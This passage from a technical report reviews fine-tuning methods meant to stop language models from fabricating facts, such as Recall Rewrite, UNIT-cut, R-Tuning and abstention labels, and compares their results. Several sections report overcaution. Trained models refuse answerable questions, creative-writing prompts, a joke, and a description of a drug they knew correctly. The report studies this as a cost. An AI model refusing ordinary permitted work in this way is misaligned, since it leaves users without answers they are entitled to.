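Developers can use reinforcement learning to try to correct a habit of fabrication after fine-tuning has taught it. They can also change the fine-tuning data so that the model doesn't learn the habit, either by removing claims the model doesn't know or by teaching it the missing facts first. Becker and colleagues call removing unknown claims "knowledge-aligned SFT" and compared four versions of it on the same data.

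In one of the Open Assistant conversations, a user asks what dark matter is. The human-written answer makes three main claims: dark matter is hypothetical, it doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field, and it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B-Base reliably recalls the first two. When asked for the percentage ten times, it gave 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Ordinary SFT on this answer would therefore train the model to state a true figure that it doesn't know.

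### Four ways to rewrite an answer

FLAME, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces human answers to factual instructions with answers from the base model. A fine-tuned model first classifies each instruction by whether it needs a factual answer, as a request for a brief history of coffee does. Instructions that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers. For each factual instruction, the team showed the base model five similar instructions with their human answers, then sampled ten new answers. They expected these to stay within what the model had stored. But a base model can guess or repeat a mistake, and this stage of FLAME has no check for either. Qwen's answer about dark matter, for example, could well include the wrong 27%.

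In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) kept the human answers but removed the quarter of the claims that the base model was least certain about. GPT-4o split each answer into single claims, the team estimated the base model's uncertainty about each claim from the probabilities the model gave to its words, and GPT-4o joined the remaining claims into a new answer. Becker and colleagues call this method UNIT-cut. It would probably delete the 85% claim, since the model gives a different number a higher probability. However, it removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows nearly all of them or very few. Token probabilities also depend on a claim's wording and its position in the answer.

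Becker and colleagues' Evidence Rewrite starts, like FLAME, with an answer from the base model. The team asks the model for a longer version, splits it into claims and looks for evidence on Wikipedia. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, drops the unsupported claims and writes a new answer from the rest, or a refusal if too little remains. In the dark matter answer, GPT-4o-mini should drop the 27% if it detects that the figure refers to something else. The result contains only claims that the base model produced and Wikipedia supports. But a lucky guess also passes, because the base model has to produce a claim only once.

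Recall Rewrite, the team's main method, returns to the human answer and tests whether the base model can consistently recall each claim in it. GPT-5 mini separates out the claims that don't require knowledge, such as opinions, and writes five differently worded questions about each of the others. The base model answers every question twice. By default, a claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

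GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims from the human answer, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left. The 85% claim failed both conditions because all ten answers about the percentage contradicted it. The rewritten answer says only that dark matter is hypothetical and doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field.

The first condition requires support from two questions because a single question may reveal the answer. The second allows some contradictions because a vague question can have several correct answers. The rule still makes mistakes. For example, the base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers about the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. But each question also asked for the city, and the model named the wrong city for three of the questions, so the rule removed the claim.

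### Results for Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each version of 3,468 Open Assistant examples, with the same settings each time. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of the 500 entities in WildHalu. The table also includes Qwen 3 Instruct, Alibaba's own finished assistant of the same size. The biography score averages the share of true claims over all 500 people and counts a refusal as 100% true.

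| Training answers | Biographies refused | True claims in biographies | Share true | Biography score | WildHalu refused | WildHalu share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (ordinary SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 2 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 6 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 | 0 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 1 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 55 | 84.2% |
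| Qwen 3 Instruct | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% | 79.3 | 85 | 85.9% |

UNIT-cut did better than its score suggests. It reduced the number of false claims in the biographies by about a third, from roughly 9,000 to 6,100, and hardly changed the number of true ones. Recall Rewrite reduced false claims to about 2,000 but also halved the number of true ones.

FLAME did no better than ordinary SFT, although Lin and colleagues had reported a clear gain with Llama 2 70B. In their test, the average share of true claims in biographies rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, and true claims fell from 21.1 to 19.9. The model also followed instructions about as well as before. On FAVA, another set of factual instructions, the share of true claims stayed at about 54%.

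The size of the models may explain the difference. A model with 70 billion parameters has stored more facts than one with four billion, so its own answers should contain fewer errors to train on. The results for Evidence Rewrite partly support this. A version of it without the request for a longer answer is close to FLAME with the unsupported claims removed, and it raised the share of true claims in biographies from 34.0% to 37.8%. It also produced fewer than half as many true claims, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. The two teams also used different methods to check facts. Running FLAME on several sizes of one model family would show whether size matters.

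Lin and colleagues' results with Llama 2 7B suggest that the idea behind FLAME has some merit even for a small model. Before their DPO runs, they used SFT to train the model on biographies it had written itself. Training on biographies written from memory gave a slightly higher share of true claims (37.9%) than training on more accurate ones written with documents (35.7%). Both shares were below the base model's 39.1%.

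Wu and colleagues found further evidence for deleting uncertain claims, using a different model and dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of long human answers with many obscure details. As they increased the training data from 10% to 100% of the set, the share of true claims fell from 56.5% to 50.2% on biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHalu. When they deleted the uncertain claims first, adding more data made the model more truthful, so the amount of training alone can't explain the decline. The decline also appeared after only three epochs, well short of the long training that caused most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, so early stopping may not be enough for long answers.

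### How much of the gain comes from refusing

The biography score gives a refusal full marks, so a model that refused to describe anyone would get a perfect score. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points, and the biographies it did write are only about 52% true on average.

Refusals also raise the share of true claims, because the model mostly refuses to describe obscure people. Among the people that both models described, about 49% of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true, compared with about 56% of Recall Rewrite's. Among everyone the ordinary SFT model described, the share was 36%. Roughly 12 points of Recall Rewrite's 20-point advantage over ordinary SFT therefore come from which people it described, and 8 from writing more accurately about them.

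Most of the refusals were justified. For 224 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused to describe, fewer than 40% of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer. The ordinary SFT model described her as a Swedish singer who had represented her country at Eurovision.

The model learned to refuse partly from the 302 refusals that GPT-5 mini had put into the training data. In another run, Becker and colleagues kept the same filter and the other 3,165 answers but included only 100 refusals. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its score fell from 76.4 to 49.7. Of its claims, 43.9% were true, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1%, and it made about 2,000 fewer true claims than UNIT-cut did. Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies may therefore come more from the refusals than from its test of each claim. Adding 302 refusals to the UNIT-cut data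 would help test this.

### Half unknown and entirely unknown

The refusals need the right surrounding data to have this effect. In the run that varied only the share of known claims, every training set contained the same 302 refusals, but the number of refused biographies fell from 214 with all claims known to 13 with half known and 4 with none. (Claims that don't require knowledge stayed in all three versions.)

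| Known claims in training answers | Biography score | Share of claims true | Estimated score without refusals | WildHalu score | WildHalu share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.9 | 51.8% | 47 | 86.1 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.5% | 37 | 80.4 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 38.4 | 39.1% | 38 | 79.5 | 79.0% |

Without refusals, the 31-point difference between the top two biography scores shrinks to about 10 points. The scores for 50% and 0% are almost the same, which is surprising if each additional unknown claim does more harm.

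One likely reason is that the team applied the 50% share within each answer, so nearly every factual answer in that set mixed claims the model could recall with claims it couldn't. The model saw hardly any answers limited to what it knew, so removing the remaining known claims would have changed very little about what it learned. Refusals also had little room to fall below 13.

Two features of the data may also have hidden some harm at 0%. The training answers in that set were shorter, with an average of 12.6 claims instead of 13.8, and the model made fewer claims in its biographies, so some errors may not have appeared. The model probably also knew some of the "unknown" claims. In the full dataset, 19% of the claims that Recall Rewrite removed were not contradicted by any answer and failed only because too few answers supported them. For example, the base model often said "language model"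 where the claim was about a "large language model".

The most useful range to test would be between 80% and 100%. About 79% of the claims requiring knowledge in the original Open Assistant answers were known to the model, so developers need to find out whether raising that share to 90% or 95% would help, or whether a few unknown claims are enough to undo the effect. The comparison also needs repeating on other models. Becker and colleagues did test the complete Recall Rewrite method on OLMo 3 7B. The share of true claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of true claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

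### The price of removing claims

Deleting true but unknown claims makes the training answers less informative, and the model learns to give less detail. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers was more helpful, models trained without the uncertain claims did worse than models trained on the full answers. But they told GPT-4o to ignore whether the answers were true, so a model could be judged less helpful for leaving out false details. In Becker and colleagues' test, UNIT-cut removed many false claims from the biographies and almost no true ones.

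Recall Rewrite also makes the model refuse questions it should answer. Becker and colleagues measured this with UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Each unanswerable question has a false premise, asks about an invented concept, or is an ordinary question with a word replaced by something that doesn't exist. The table compares ordinary SFT with Recall Rewrite. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

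| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Word replaced | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

In the last group, the model refused almost half of the questions that had answers. On WildHalu, it refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although all 21 claims in the ordinary SFT model's description were true.

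Some of this comes from mistakes in the rewritten data. GPT-5 mini replaced seven answers with refusals even though the filter had removed none of their claims, including the answer to a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten pizza. In 114 of the 302 refusals, the filter had removed at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge. The data also contained a refusal to tell a joke. After fine-tuning, the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, which needs little or no factual knowledge. Becker and colleagues suggest never inserting a refusal when the filter has removed nothing, but this would fix only the seven clearest cases. General ability otherwise fell only slightly, from an average of 69.8% to 68.9% on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following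 and common misconceptions.

Testing every claim is also slow, and Qwen had to give nearly 400,000 answers. It wasn't very expensive at this scale. The calls to GPT-5 mini cost $43.98 in total, or about $12,700 per million answers of similar length. A developer adapting the same data to another base model could reuse the claims and questions, which would reduce the GPT-5 mini cost to around $14, but would have to test every claim again. Answers that combine many facts with long reasoning are harder to break into testable claims. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful for diagnosis than as a complete way to prepare large training sets.

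### Supplying the missing facts first

A developer can teach the model the 85% figure before fine-tuning instead of deleting it from the answer. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2025), Liu, Chang and colleagues do this with a method called Prereq-Tune, which uses one set of added weights for learning facts and another for learning how to answer.

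In the knowledge stage, they train the first set of weights on the facts that the fine-tuning answers will need. They then freeze those weights and train the second set on the answers. By this point the model can recall that dark matter makes up 85% of matter, so the example no longer requires it to produce a fact it doesn't have. After training, they remove the knowledge weights and keep the skill weights. The finished model should still know how to answer, but it has to rely on the facts stored in the base model. It won't keep the new fact about dark matter, so the method doesn't suit developers who want to add knowledge.

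If new facts interfere with old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues argue, removing the knowledge weights should also remove most of that interference, because those weights hold the new facts. Self-distillation and freezing parts of the model also limit this interference.

The facts don't have to be true, because the finished model isn't meant to keep them. Liu and colleagues therefore also use invented ones, which the base model can't already know. They can teach different versions of the same fact to separate sets of knowledge weights, such as two birthplaces for an invented person. The skill weights have to work with both sets, so they can't lower the loss by memorising either birthplace and must learn to use whatever the attached knowledge weights contain.

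This is a direct way to discourage a model from ignoring what it has stored, and Liu and colleagues report better factual accuracy than earlier methods on short questions and long answers. But data in which the model knows every answer can't teach it to abstain, so it would also need examples of abstention or a suitable reward.

### Changing the loss or the order of training

PRISM, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps the training answers and changes the loss on words that state facts. The team gives each sentence a risk score r between 0 and 1, where a higher score means its facts have less support. If a sentence relies directly on a riskier one before it, it takes on the higher score. The loss becomes

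loss = SFT loss + λ · average of αₜ · (−log(1 − pₜ))

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to the training token at position t, and the average covers only tokens in factual statements. The added term grows as the model becomes more confident, so it pushes against the usual training signal. The weight αₜ equals r if the token passes two checks, and 0 otherwise. The token must already be the model's first choice, and it must remain the first choice after its probability has been multiplied by 1 − r and the probabilities of the other tokens have been raised to make up the difference.

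Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.6, the next most likely token has 0.3, and r is 0.5. Halving 0.6 gives 0.3, while the other token rises to 0.525 and becomes the most likely, so there is no penalty. Oddly, a sentence with the highest possible risk, r = 1, never gets a penalty, because its tokens would never remain the most likely.

PRISM addresses a slightly different problem from the knowledge gap, because its risk score depends on how well supported a statement is, not on whether the base model has stored it. The 85% figure is well supported, so its risk score should be low, even though Qwen is more likely to produce 27%. PRISM would therefore change little about how ordinary SFT teaches the figure.

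Its gains were small. The average over three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three tests supplied relevant text, so they don't measure fabrication from memory. The results also appear noisy. Setting λ to 0.01 should leave training very close to ordinary SFT, yet one instruction-following score fell by seven points. The same score rose by almost three points when λ was 0.1.

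Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with NOVA, which removes whole training examples that are unfamiliar to the base model. NOVA raised the factual average slightly for both Qwen models but lowered it from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama. Discarding a whole example is less precise than editing its answer, because it also removes the claims the model already knows and whatever the example teaches about following instructions.

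In *Gradual Learning*, Li and colleagues changed the order of training instead. They fine-tuned each model on its MaybeKnown facts, then graded all the questions again. In a second stage, they trained it on the facts that were now MaybeKnown, mixed with a sample of the facts it knew well. A question about dark matter's percentage would stay out of the first stage and enter the second only if the model had begun to answer it correctly some of the time.

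The second stage raised Qwen2-7B's test accuracy from 32.98% to 33.80%, and Llama 3 8B's from 39.16% to 39.59%. Accuracy on facts that Qwen2 already knew well when training began rose from 85.0% to 86.9%, which suggests that the second stage reversed some forgetting. A further round brought no improvement. These gains are small given that more than 169,000 questions had to be graded again. The experiment also didn't test whether the models fabricated less when they had no answer.

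### What developers say they do

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers adopted the principle that fine-tuning should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. They took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. They then sampled several answers from the model and had Llama 3 judge them against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they had Llama 3 write a refusal and trained it on that. For example, if a passage gave a figure as 85% and Llama 3 kept answering 27%, the training answer would be a refusal.

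This procedure tests the model's knowledge much as Recall Rewrite does, but it creates new examples instead of editing existing ones. It doesn't by itself remove unknown claims from the rest of the fine-tuning data. Because it starts from pre-training text, researchers can find facts that the model has seen but didn't learn well enough to recall.

A company's full training process doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat 70B, a previous-generation model that Meta had trained on its own data, and found that its biographies averaged 23.4 true claims and 43.6 false ones. Their own model, fine-tuned only on Open Assistant answers, made nearly as many true claims and far fewer false ones.

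A larger fine-tuning set isn't enough either. Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the public Tülu 3 data, which is much larger than Open Assistant. That model refused only one biography, and 34.4% of its claims were true, a slightly smaller share than with Open Assistant. Qwen 3 Instruct did far better, with 243 refusals and more true claims than any other model in the comparison. But its fine-tuning data and intermediate versions aren't public, so outside researchers can't tell whether it learned this from the answers it imitated, from later rewards or from both.

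## Teaching the model to say it does not know

A developer who finds that the base model has no record of Benedict can also keep the question in the fine-tuning data and change the answer from "Hubbard County" to "I don't know". This trains the model to abstain, which data made up entirely of known answers can't do. Schulman asked for such examples in April 2023, and two research groups published methods for making them before the end of that year.

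### R-Tuning

The method of Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, has four steps:

1. Ask the base model every question in the training set once.
2. Compare its replies with the reference answers. Questions with a matching reply go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Keep the reference answer in both sets, but add a follow-up question asking whether the model is sure of it. The reply is "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain one.
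4. Fine-tune the model on both sets with the ordinary loss.

For the question about Benedict, the model trains on "Hubbard County" followed by "I am unsure", so the loss is

loss = −log p(Hubbard County | question) − log p(unsure | question, Hubbard County)

The first term is the same as in ordinary SFT, so training still pushes the model to name a county it hasn't stored. The second term only teaches it to add a warning. A variant replaces the reference answer with the expression of uncertainty, which removes the first term. Later papers often use the name R-Tuning for this variant. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does so, and chose the method because many researchers had adopted it.

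The original version also has a mismatch between training and use. In training, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer that the model failed to give when tested, but in use the model has to rate its own answer. If it had learned to write "unsure" only after answers it wouldn't have given, it would mark all of its own answers as sure.

That didn't happen when Zhang and colleagues tested the models on questions that have no answer. The table gives the percentage of these questions that the base model, the ordinarily fine-tuned model and the R-Tuning model each declined to answer. The prompt for the first two included the option to decline.

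| Model | False premises | Invented concepts | Other unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 10 → 2 → 87 | 7 → 1 → 96 | 19 → 5 → 91 |
| LLaMA 7B | 9 → 18 → 97 | 2 → 21 → 99 | 17 → 35 → 95 |
| LLaMA 13B | 24 → 6 → 96 | 5 → 2 → 98 | 28 → 12 → 97 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made two of the three models less willing to decline, as Schulman and Goldberg predicted, but it made LLaMA 7B more willing (the first two numbers in each cell). A model that declined every question would score 100%, so R-Tuning's high scores don't show on their own that the models can tell which questions they can answer.

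On questions that do have answers, Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU subjects absent from training, LLaMA 13B scored 67.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.4% after R-Tuning. But on unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA 7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6%) than without it (78.1%).

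### Ten answers instead of one

A single test can't distinguish a fact the model has stored firmly from a lucky guess. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama 2 Chat 13B and used the share of correct answers to write the training data. They compared several ways of doing this:

- "Absolute" treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct. The training answer is then a correct one from the sample, and otherwise an apology for being unable to answer.
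- "Confidence" uses the same cut-off but puts a statement of confidence before each known answer, such as "I'm about 90% confident".
- "Multisample" includes every question ten times, keeping each correct answer and replacing each wrong one with the apology.

Suppose the model gets a question right three times in ten. Absolute trains it to answer. Multisample gives it three examples of answering and seven of declining, so the loss is lowest when it declines 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested the models by always taking the most likely token, which means a model with a 70% chance of declining always declines. Multisample therefore works roughly like a rule to answer only when the model is right at least 50% of the time, while Absolute sets that cut-off at 10%.

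In the table, "unknown" questions are those the model didn't answer correctly before or after training, and "known" questions are those it answered correctly before training. A reply counts as accurate if it contains the right answer, even if it also contains an apology.

| Method | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
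| An instruction to decline if unsure | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| SFT with true answers to unknown questions | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 simple questions that the original model had answered correctly. The model trained on true answers to every question got 12.3% of them wrong. Absolute, which was trained on the same questions but with apologies as the answers to the unknown ones, failed to give the right answer to 4.1%. About a quarter of the training questions had answers the model could hardly have known, so this is further evidence that training on such answers damages the recall of other facts, and it suggests that training on apologies instead does less damage.

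Sampling can also sort questions without an answer key. In a second version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and calculated their entropy, which is 0 if all ten agree and 2.3 if they all differ. They labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". This version scored about as well as the first, but it has two weaknesses. Qwen gave the wrong figure for dark matter ten times out of ten, so the rule would label that question "sure". And if a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions, labelling half "unsure" must mislabel at least 30% of all the questions.

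### What the relabelling run gained and lost

Gekhman and colleagues took their training set of half Known and half Unknown examples and changed every Unknown answer to "I don't know". At early stopping, the resulting model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 61.8%, compared with 43.0% for the model trained on the true answers. After 50 epochs, its accuracy was still 61.8%, while the other model's had fallen to 38.8%.

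However, the relabelled model answered only 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs. Multiplying accuracy by the share answered gives the results per hundred questions:

| Training answers for Unknown examples | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
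| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The model did not recall more facts after relabelling. At early stopping, it gave 6.7 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose because it also gave 34.6 fewer wrong answers. This is a worthwhile tradeoff if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is probably true for most uses.

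Long training did little harm, as the interference account predicts, because the relabelled set contained no new facts to store. The number of correct answers still fell by about two per hundred because the model became slightly more cautious. The totals don't show how many of the declined questions the base model could have answered.

### A signal of knowing

Relabelled examples can help with new questions only if something inside the model differs between facts it has stored and facts it hasn't. Without that difference, the model could memorise which training questions to answer with "I don't know", or learn to give that answer at a fixed rate, as the model with random labels did in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

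In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with up to 52 billion parameters could predict which questions they would answer correctly. They added an output to each model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model would answer a given question correctly. The training target was the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. The predictions worked well on new questions of the same kind. A model trained only on trivia could also separate, to some extent, the mathematics and programming problems it could solve from those it couldn't, though the probabilities were often wrong. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, although the training prompts had contained only questions.

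A model could make such predictions by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so its predictions depended partly on something specific to that model.

In 2025, researchers traced part of the mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever the model was replying to a user. When the question named someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features for known people and known answers suppressed this group. When it named someone unfamiliar, Michael Batkin, the group stayed active, and the model said it couldn't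 tell which sport he played. When the researchers strengthened the "known" features, the model named a sport at random.

The same model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball when given plain text to continue. This fits the idea that a text predictor normally guesses and that fine-tuning connects an existing familiarity signal to refusal. But the evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

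The signal can also fail because a model can recognise a person's name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them led the model to decline to answer. The signal is therefore likely to be less reliable for questions about lesser-known details of familiar people, which are common.

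Asking a model to judge an answer also has limits. Gekhman and colleagues labelled facts as unknown when PaLM 2-S gave the true answer a low probability of being correct. When this method and repeated sampling labelled the same number of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model later answered more of the "unknown" questions correctly under the first method. The model's own judgement was therefore less reliable than repeated sampling for sorting the training data.

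### Results on newer models

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, repeated R-Tuning on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, using the variant that replaces the answer. They also examined the signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of a question and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and the distance from it is

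d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where x is the internal state and the probe learns w and b. The probe was reliable for questions far from the boundary. For the nearest tenth, its score for separating known from unknown questions was below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Labels in this "gray zone" depend partly on luck, so two questions that look alike to the model can get opposite labels.

The GeoDe method trains only on the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary. The table compares it with R-Tuning and a plain instruction to decline when unsure. The score, out of 100, counts both correct answers to known questions and refusals to answer unknown ones. Both training methods used only TriviaQA questions.

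| Test questions | Llama 3: instruction | Llama 3: R-Tuning | Llama 3: GeoDe | Qwen3: instruction | Qwen3: R-Tuning | Qwen3: GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

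R-Tuning worked well on the kind of question used in training. On other kinds, it was hardly better than the instruction, except for Llama 3 on SciQ. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 became much better at declining unknown questions but much worse at answering known ones, so the two changes cancelled out.

GeoDe's advantage over R-Tuning is fairly small, and a simpler filter achieves much of it. When An and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen3 answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times, the TriviaQA score was 76.2, compared with 75.6 for one of the two versions of GeoDe. They tested no model larger than eight billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the largest current models.

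Other recent work also suggests that learning to abstain may not transfer well. In its review of the field, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) concludes that current models are still poor at abstaining, that training them to abstain in one domain often fails to help in others, and that later fine-tuning can weaken the ability. In one experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the instruction was missing from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had apparently learned to follow the instruction rather than to check whether it had an answer.

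### Refusing too much

The main drawback of this remedy is over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) quotes earlier results in which training of this kind reduced one model's accuracy by more than a third on both TriviaQA (from 45.05% to 28.57%) and Natural Questions (from 24.65% to 15.93%). The refusals under Recall Rewrite had a similar effect.

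A model can over-refuse even when the answer is in the prompt. An and colleagues also gave a model questions together with a document containing the answer. Before R-Tuning, the model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. Afterwards, it answered 61.0% correctly and 11.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Per hundred questions, it gave about 10 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, a much worse trade-off than in Gekhman and colleagues' run.

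Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the conflicting labels that An and colleagues later described. If one question about a hamlet is labeled "Hubbard County" and a very similar one is labeled "I don't know", the model may learn to decline both. To avoid this, they use "I don't know" only for questions the model answers both incorrectly and inconsistently.

Better labels can reduce over-refusal but probably can't remove it. When An and colleagues varied the share of known questions in a training set of 20,000, a larger share produced more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Starting with the harmful requests substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct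 answers, while starting with the questions did not.

Another option is to train the model to report its confidence separately, without changing its answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) does this with a small set of added weights, partly to avoid harming the model's question answering. A developer can then choose a different confidence cut-off for each use, whereas a model trained to say "I don't know" has one built in.

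### Labels that go stale

Whether "I don't know" is the right answer to a question depends on the model and its stage of training, so fine-tuning itself can make that answer wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the MMLU questions it knew best, then tested it again on the others. Among questions where it had given the correct option a probability below one half, the probability rose for 69%. Many of these rises may have been too small to change the model's answer, but some "I don't know" labels would have been wrong before training finished. Zhu and colleagues therefore run this short training first and drop the label from any question on which the model improves.

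The problem is larger when developers reuse data for a bigger model. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model showed no sign of storing 85% of the facts they tested, while the largest lacked only 23%. If a developer wrote "I don't know" as the answer for that 85% and then trained the largest model on the same data, at least 62 of every 85 such answers, or 73%, would teach it to say it doesn't know a fact it had stored.

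Labels can also become wrong in the other direction, when later training damages the model's recall of a fact it once knew. Training on the confident answer then teaches the model to guess. Developers therefore need to retest what the model knows whenever they change the base model or add a substantial stage of training. Rewards for abstention avoid this problem because the scorer grades the current model's answers.

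Tests of abstention also become outdated. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023 because those papers could not have been in Llama 2's training data. A model trained on more recent data may know some of the answers, and the test would then count its correct replies as failures to abstain.
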